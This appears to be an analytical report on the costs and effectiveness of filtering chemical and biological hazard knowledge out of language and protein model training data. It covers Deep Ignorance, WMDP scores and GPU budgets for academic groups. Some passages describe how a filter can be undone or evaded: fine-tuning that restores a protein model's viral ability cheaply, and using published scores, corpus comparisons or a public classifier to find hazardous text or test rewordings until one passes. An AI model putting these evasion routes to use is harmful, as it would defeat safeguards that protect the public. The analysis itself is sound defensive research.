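Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, argues that the main drawback of filtering is lost scientific usefulness. He says Anthropic looked into filtering out information about chemical and biological weapons and found that removing only directly related material had a fairly small effect on what models could do. A larger effect would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expects filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things up. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that block dangerous exchanges with a deployed model.

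Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that his project had brought WMDP scores close to chance without a notable loss on college-level biology. Replacing the removed documents with harmless general biology had prevented most of the damage. He also asked for details that Wei hadn't given, such as how thorough Anthropic's filter was, whether anyone had replaced the removed text, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks.

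Unlike Wei's, O'Brien's results are public, which counts in their favour, but they answer only part of the objection. The filtered models came close to chance only on the cloze test, and still scored 34% to 37% on the multiple-choice questions after the guessable ones were removed. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test.

The evidence that useful biology knowledge survived filtering is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues measured it with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. That makes sense for checking harmless biology, but a virologist or gene therapist would notice a loss in the overlapping material. The two remaining subjects have about 450 questions together, so each score has a sampling error of about two points, which could hide a small loss. A model can also pass a college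 exam and still be little help in planning an experiment.

Filtering had only a modest effect on WMDP scores in Anthropic's experiment, which supports the first half of Wei's argument. The experiment doesn't test the second half, because Chen and colleagues didn't publish results for a filter broad enough to remove most of that knowledge. To settle the question, someone would have to give scientists a filtered and an unfiltered model and compare how much each helps with their work. Training two models of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $62,000, excluding the scientists' pay.

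O'Brien suggests a way around the trade-off. A developer could offer the filtered model to the public and continue training a copy on the removed text for registered scientists. For the roughly 42 billion pretraining tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged, the extra training would take about

42 / 550 × 15,600 ≈ 1,200 GPU-hours, or $2,400.

Roland and colleagues tried a similar approach with 800-million-parameter models. Copies that were later trained on a removed subject performed about as well on it as models that had trained on it from the start.

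Wei's objection is weaker for a university group that releases its model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers that Anthropic relies on, so the group has fewer alternatives to filtering. The objection is probably stronger for cyber than for biology, because many more people use language models for programming than for virology.

### Protein models and catalogued sequences

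Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model, for example, learns to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Filtering its training data takes very little compute because public databases already record which organism each protein comes from.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested data filtering on models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of the 49.9 million sequences in their database had a number identifying its source organism, so they removed viral proteins by dropping the 434,907 sequences (0.88%) whose numbers belonged to viruses. This required no classifier or threshold. Web pages have no equivalent label for dangerous content, so a filter has to process their text.

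A catalogue can miss relevant proteins, because some proteins from other organisms closely resemble viral ones. The researchers' strictest filter removed these too, which required comparing sequences with one another and raised the share removed to 4.77%. Even this filter left the models' predictions for non-viral proteins almost unchanged.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. In the largest model, removing all viral sequences lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. In a mid-sized model, narrower filters mostly affected performance on the virus families they removed, so a developer can't count on a narrow filter to weaken a model on other viruses.

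But undoing the protection cost only $47 to $79, at $4 per GPU-hour, because fine-tuning the largest filtered model on viral sequences restored its ability to predict them. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and curating those sequences, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the data is public. For text, O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. An attacker can use the same protein catalogue that makes filtering easy to choose which sequences to download.

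## Whether an academic group can afford the filtering

A university group can run a filter on rented GPUs, on its university's machines or on free computing time from a public programme. Rental prices give a dollar value for the compute in all three cases.

### GPU prices in late 2026

Renting an H100 on demand costs about $2 to $12 an hour, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), written for the GPU marketplace Akash. Most offers fall between $2 and $7, and the median is near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance. Earlier sections assumed $2, which is near the bottom of the market. The budgets below use a low price of $2 and a high price of $6.

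SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. Shortages hurt filtering less than training because a training run needs many closely linked GPUs at the same time, while a scan can use whatever is free. That includes the interruptible machines that some companies rent for under $2 an hour. If the company takes a machine back, the group loses only the work on the files that machine was scanning.

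Buying makes little sense for filtering alone. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* lists a server with eight H100s at $400,000 or more. At the median rental price, the same money would rent eight GPUs for

400,000 / (8 × 3.39) ≈ 14,700 hours,

or about 20 months without a break. The two-stage run in *Deep Ignorance* would keep such a server busy for 15 days.

### Three projects and their budgets

The first project repeats the two-stage filtering of O'Brien and colleagues on 500 billion pretraining tokens and 50 billion annealing tokens. It takes up to 2,880 GPU-hours as published, or perhaps 290 with more efficient software.

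The second runs a small classifier over 15 trillion tokens. The low estimate of 11,700 GPU-hours is the FineWeb-Edu scan, corrected for the text its classifier probably skipped. The high estimate of about 56,000 uses the rate of Essential AI's scan, in which a larger model wrote out its labels. (Essential AI used a different chip, and the budget prices its hours as if they were H100 hours.)

In the third project, a language model judge reads the same 15 trillion tokens. Using GPT-6 Luna would cost about $814,000 with short instructions and one-token verdicts. The high estimate is for Qwen3-235B, which would need 3.1 million GPU-hours at its measured speed. Essential AI's 32-billion-parameter teacher would need about 2.9 million.

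| | Two-stage filter, 550 billion tokens | Small classifier, 15 trillion tokens | Judge, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | $580–17,300 | $23,400–338,000 | $0.81–18.8 million |
| Preparation | $180–14,100 | $180–14,100 | $0–10,000 |
| Recall audit | $1,900–15,200 | $1,900–15,200 | $1,900–15,200 |
| Storage and transfer | $130–310 | $3,600–8,400 | $3,600–8,400 |
| Repeated attempts | $470–27,800 | $18,900–543,000 | $0.66–30 million |
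| Total | $3,300–75,000 | $48,000–920,000 | $1.5–49 million |

The low preparation figure is for a group that starts from WMDP's labelled papers and repeats the steps in *Deep Ignorance*, which take about 90 GPU-hours at training speed. The high figure is based on the slower speed of Essential AI's scan and includes $10,000 for specialists to label 5,000 documents, which a chemistry filter would require. A judge needs no training, but the group may still want labelled documents to test it on.

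An audit's size depends on how rare the missed documents are, so auditing a larger corpus doesn't cost more. Sampling by score takes 116 GPU-hours and about 28 hours of specialists' time, at an assumed $60 an hour. A simple random sample takes 940 GPU-hours and 160 hours of specialists' time.

At four bytes per token, the corpora fill 2.2 and 60 terabytes. The low figures for storage assume $20 per terabyte per month for three months. Large cloud companies also charge for moving data out, and at an assumed eight cents per gigabyte, moving 60 terabytes costs $4,800. A group can avoid nearly all of that charge by scanning the text where it is stored and moving out only the scores. At the average document length in Essential AI's corpus, 15 trillion tokens make 14.75 billion documents. With four bytes per score, the scores fill 59 gigabytes and cost less than $5 to move.

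Projects rarely report how much compute they used on discarded work. *It's All Training* (2026) does so for SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from Wikipedia articles. The whole project used 16,044 GPU-hours, 2.6 times the 6,145 used for the final corpus. The total includes 4,936 hours of model training; without them, the ratio is 1.8. The budget therefore adds between 0.8 and 1.6 times the compute needed for a scan to allow for discarded work. This range is a loose guide because generating text is a different job from filtering it.

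The allowance for repeats is probably too high for the two larger projects, because a group can debug its filter on a sample instead of all 15 trillion tokens. Ten trials on 1% of the corpus add a tenth to the cost of the scan. A more likely figure for the second project is based on Essential AI's model with a classification head, which would need about 21,700 GPU-hours for the scan. At the median price, the scan would cost $73,000 and the trials another $7,000.

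The first project fits in a modest research budget, even at its high estimate. A well-funded group with efficient software could afford the second. The third is too expensive for nearly every university group. Even after an 80% price cut, its cheapest version would cost about $300,000.

The table does not include salaries. At an assumed $8,000 a month including overheads, a researcher who spends three months building and checking the filter costs $24,000, more than the entire low budget for the first project.

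### University machines and public allocations

Many groups would not pay rental prices. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a new University of Utah supercomputer that serves the whole state. It has 264 H200s, which match the H100's peak speed and have more memory. The university's researchers also have guest access to about 400 GPUs on machines that other groups own. The table shows how long each scan would take on a single server and on the whole supercomputer.

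| Scan | GPU-hours | 8 GPUs | 264 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filter, 550 billion tokens | 290–2,880 | 1.5–15 days | 1–11 hours |
| Small classifier, 15 trillion tokens | 11,700–56,000 | 2–10 months | 2–9 days |
| 70-billion-parameter judge at training speed, 15 trillion tokens | 1 million | 15 years | 5 months |

Such a machine would have enough storage and bandwidth. The 60 terabytes of text would fill 6% of its roughly one petabyte of fast temporary storage, and its 100-gigabit connection could deliver the text in 80 minutes. Getting the GPUs would be harder, because other researchers want them too. A single server is enough for the first project, but the second needs a share of a large cluster.

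In the United States, researchers can also apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives out computing time from government centres and companies. According to Atkins and colleagues, applicants to its pilot programme can submit a proposal of under three pages at any time and get an answer within three months. The programme's priorities include AI security and open datasets, so a filtering project should qualify. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024.

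Voltage Park, a GPU cloud company involved in the NAIRR pilot, promises a million H100-hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). Split evenly among 800 projects, that would be 1,250 hours each. This would be enough for an efficient version of the first project but far too little for the second, which would need between 1% and 6% of Voltage Park's whole contribution. Real awards vary with the proposal, and other companies and centres also contribute.

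NAIRR also offers credits for commercial models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). A group could use these credits to label pages, and would not need many of them. Penedo and colleagues labelled 460,000 pages for FineWeb-Edu. At 1,000 tokens per page, having GPT-6 Luna read that many pages costs $23, excluding the tokens for instructions and answers.

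Some larger grants exclude work on filtering training data. Nvidia gives academics up to 30,000 H100-hours, but Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* lists the eligible fields as robotics, autonomous vehicles, mobile networks and federated learning.

In Europe, SYNTH shows that public allocations of computing time can cover a project of this size. Its developers, at the French company Pleias and several universities, had time on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona through EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme. They also had a French national allocation. The 16,044 GPU-hours they used would be enough for the first project five times over, or for the low estimate of the second. In Britain, *Deep Ignorance* used the academic cluster Isambard to test how well its models resisted tampering.

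### Which part of the work is expensive

Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI and a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told *Fortune* that cost keeps most academic and nonprofit groups out of this kind of research. Goldman's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) paraphrases her as saying that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and time-consuming.

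The expense is mostly training. All the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* fell under a compute contract worth $476,000. The released models come from four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens and six annealing runs of 50 billion, or 2.3 trillion tokens altogether. At the published cost of 15,632 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens, that is

15,632 × 2,300 / 550 ≈ 65,000 GPU-hours.

The filtering run took at most 2,880 GPU-hours, or 4% as many. At $2 to $6 an hour, it would cost between 1.2% and 3.6% of the contract. The contract may not have covered this cost, because EleutherAI credits the cloud company CoreWeave with donating GPUs for developing the filters.

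Dividing $476,000 by 65,000 hours gives about $7.30 per GPU-hour, which is high even for 2026. The contract probably also paid for test runs, unreleased models and idle time. A rented cluster costs the same whether or not it is busy. At $2 an hour per GPU, the 128 H100s that O'Brien and colleagues trained on cost about $6,100 a day, which is more than the whole filtering run costs at the same rate.

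Testing whether a filter works costs far more than running it. The test requires at least two models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. At the model size used in *Deep Ignorance*, training both takes 31,000 GPU-hours and costs $63,000 to $188,000, while the paper's filtering costs $5,800 to $17,300. A group could instead train two 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each in about 120 GPU-hours, but models that small would probably score near chance on WMDP with or without a filter. The group would have to compare how well the models predict hazardous text instead.

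Biderman's remark is therefore right about the research as a whole but has little bearing on filtering alone. A group that is already training a model can add a filter for a few percent of its budget. The remark about time applies more directly to filtering, because someone has to define the hazard, check the labels and fix the software.

### Scanning less text

A group that trains on 500 billion tokens does not need to scan all 15 trillion. It can first draw a sample of 550 billion, which leaves room for removals, and scan only that. At the rates used for the second project, scanning the sample with a small classifier would take 430 to 2,060 GPU-hours and cost $860 to $12,400. This is about what the two-stage pipeline costs, and it avoids the blocklist's limit on recall.

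Filtering only the annealing text is cheaper still. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier's scan of flagged annealing documents would take about 4 GPU-hours at training speed. But it would leave most of the hazardous knowledge in place. EleutherAI also released the unfiltered model as it was before annealing, and it already averaged 37.2% on the two WMDP tests, compared with 39.7% afterwards. Guessing scores 25%, so the model had

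(37.2 − 25) / (39.7 − 25) ≈ 83%

of its final above-chance score before it saw any annealing text. The annealing text was also unusually rich in science, so an ordinary mix would probably contribute even less.

The same objection applies to a group that starts from someone else's open model and filters only its own additional training text. The filter can keep that text from adding hazardous knowledge, but it can't remove what the model learned earlier.

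Another way to reduce scanning is to avoid web text. SYNTH's generators worked from about 58,000 articles containing some 80 million tokens, which GPT-6 Luna could judge for $4. But generating the final corpus of almost 80 billion tokens took 6,145 GPU-hours, or about 77,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which is 20 times the rate of Essential AI's scan. The generators can add things that were not in the articles, so the group should also scan a sample of their output.

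### Keeping the scores

A group that stores every document's score can change its threshold without scanning the corpus again. The scores for 15 trillion tokens take up 59 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and applying a new threshold takes minutes.

This flexibility is useful because nobody knows the right threshold in advance. O'Brien and colleagues made filtered corpora with two thresholds for the same classifier, and the resulting models differed noticeably:

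| Filter in pretraining and annealing | Pretraining documents removed | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% | 44.9% |
| Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| Two-stage, threshold 0.0105 | Not stated | 30.5% | 43.9% |

The stricter threshold lowered the WMDP average by another three points and made no measurable difference to MMLU. Reusing the stored scores to build the second corpus takes almost no extra compute, but training the second model still takes a full run.

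The scores should come with the document's identifier and the version of the classifier. For long documents, the score of each chunk is also worth keeping, so that the group can later remove one passage instead of the whole document. A pipeline that starts with a blocklist scores only the documents that the blocklist flags, so changing the threshold cannot catch any that the blocklist missed.

If the group also stores the classifier's vectors, it can change its definition of "hazardous" without scanning the corpus again. The vectors for Essential AI's corpus would fill about 42 terabytes and cost $840 a month to store at the assumed price. A new scan with a classification head costs about $70,000 at $2 an hour, so storing the vectors would cost less than one new scan for almost seven years.

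### Reusing published labels

An academic group spends the least on scanning when it reuses labels that someone else has already paid to produce. Essential AI's published labels include a subject code for each document, from a public-domain system similar to the Dewey Decimal codes that libraries use. In the earlier comparison with fastText, selecting the codes for computing from the teacher model's labels kept 7.5% of the crawl and recovered 96.5% of pages from vetted programming websites. The student model, which produced the published labels, did about as well. Also requiring a suitable page type, such as reference or forum, reduced the share of the crawl kept with the student's labels to 4.9% and the recall to 95.8%.

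A group could use the codes for biology, chemistry and medicine in the same way, with a database query and no GPUs. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* describes a selection of science, engineering, medical and computing pages with 1.74 trillion tokens, about 7% of the corpus. A small classifier could process this selection for $2,700 to $39,000, compared with $37,000 to $540,000 for all 24 trillion tokens. GPT-6 Luna could process a narrower medical selection of 433 billion tokens for about $22,000.

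A hazard filter should use the subject codes from those selections without the quality conditions, which were meant to produce good training text. The medical selection requires pages to be technically correct and leaves out forums, personal blogs and tutorials. Dangerous instructions may well appear on the pages this excludes. Dropping the quality conditions would mean the filter has to read more text.

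Subject codes can only be a first stage because they describe a page's topic, not whether it is dangerous. A vaccine trial and a method for making a virus more transmissible could have the same subject code. Deleting every page with a computing subject code would remove almost all programming text along with the code for cyberattacks.

The codes can also miss hazardous pages. A page about nerve agents might count as chemistry, medicine, military science or history. Essential AI allows a second code for each document, and checking both would help. The recall figures come from websites that are almost entirely about programming, so they don't show how well the codes work on mixed sites. Narrow codes are less reliable than broad ones. The student's kappa agreement with the reference models was 0.81 for two-digit codes such as "mathematics" but 0.63 for three-digit codes such as "algebra". A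 group should therefore select broad subjects, then audit a sample of the pages it left out.

Published labels are most useful to a group that trains on the labelled corpus. Other corpora drawn from Common Crawl contain many of the same pages, and a group might match the labels to those pages by web address, but a page's text may have changed between crawls.

### Private filters and public hazard scores

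Large developers already reuse their filters but don't share them. For its open-weight model, OpenAI reported "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Reuse saved OpenAI the work of defining the hazard and training a new classifier, though it still had to scan any new text. Nobody outside the company can use the filter or measure its recall. Biderman complained to *Fortune* that companies with the resources for this work are "incredibly secretive" about it.

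A university group could publish its hazard scores, as Essential AI published its subject codes, so that others wouldn't have to repeat the scan. But an attacker could use those scores to find the most hazardous documents on the web.

The risk depends on how much the scores reveal. In the earlier example, 0.1% of a billion documents are hazardous, and the filter catches 98% of them but wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents. If the group publishes only the list of flagged documents, 1.9% of that list is hazardous. An attacker still has to search through 51 million documents, but each one is 19 times as likely to be hazardous as a random document from the whole corpus.

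Exact scores reveal much more, because an attacker can search the highest-scoring documents first. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the 590,000 highest-scoring documents would include about half of the hazardous ones, and 83% of those 590,000 would be hazardous. A group that wants to share its results should therefore publish its filtering decisions and keep the scores private, even though other groups then could not choose their own threshold.

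Publishing only the filtered corpus doesn't solve the problem if the original is public. Anyone can compare the two, and the missing documents are exactly the flagged ones. The group could hide them by also leaving out a random half of the harmless-looking documents:

- documents missing: 51 million flagged + 474.5 million left out at random ≈ 525 million
- hazardous documents among them: 980,000 + 10,000 = 990,000
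- hazardous share: 990,000 / 525 million ≈ 0.19%

If the group also removes a random half of the corpus, the share of flagged documents among those removed is only about twice their share in the whole corpus, so an attacker would learn very little by comparing the published version with the original. The group loses half its text, which it can spare if it has trillions of tokens. But it has to remove the same random half from every version it publishes. If the halves differed, the documents missing from all the versions would mostly be the flagged ones.

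Publishing the classifier instead would let other groups filter their own text. It would also let an attacker run the same scan to find hazardous text, for as little as $580 on a corpus the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance* if the two-stage pipeline runs efficiently. An attacker with some money and skill can build a rough filter anyway, so keeping the classifier secret mainly slows down people who lack both. Someone could also use a public classifier to test rewordings of a hazardous page until one passes.

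Controlled access is probably the best compromise for the scores. Researchers already have to register and apply to download WMDP's hazard-proxy papers. Under the same arrangement, approved groups could get the full scores and set their own threshold, while the public gets the filtered text. Someone would have to review the applications and keep the files secure, and a university group may find that continuing work harder to fund than the scan.
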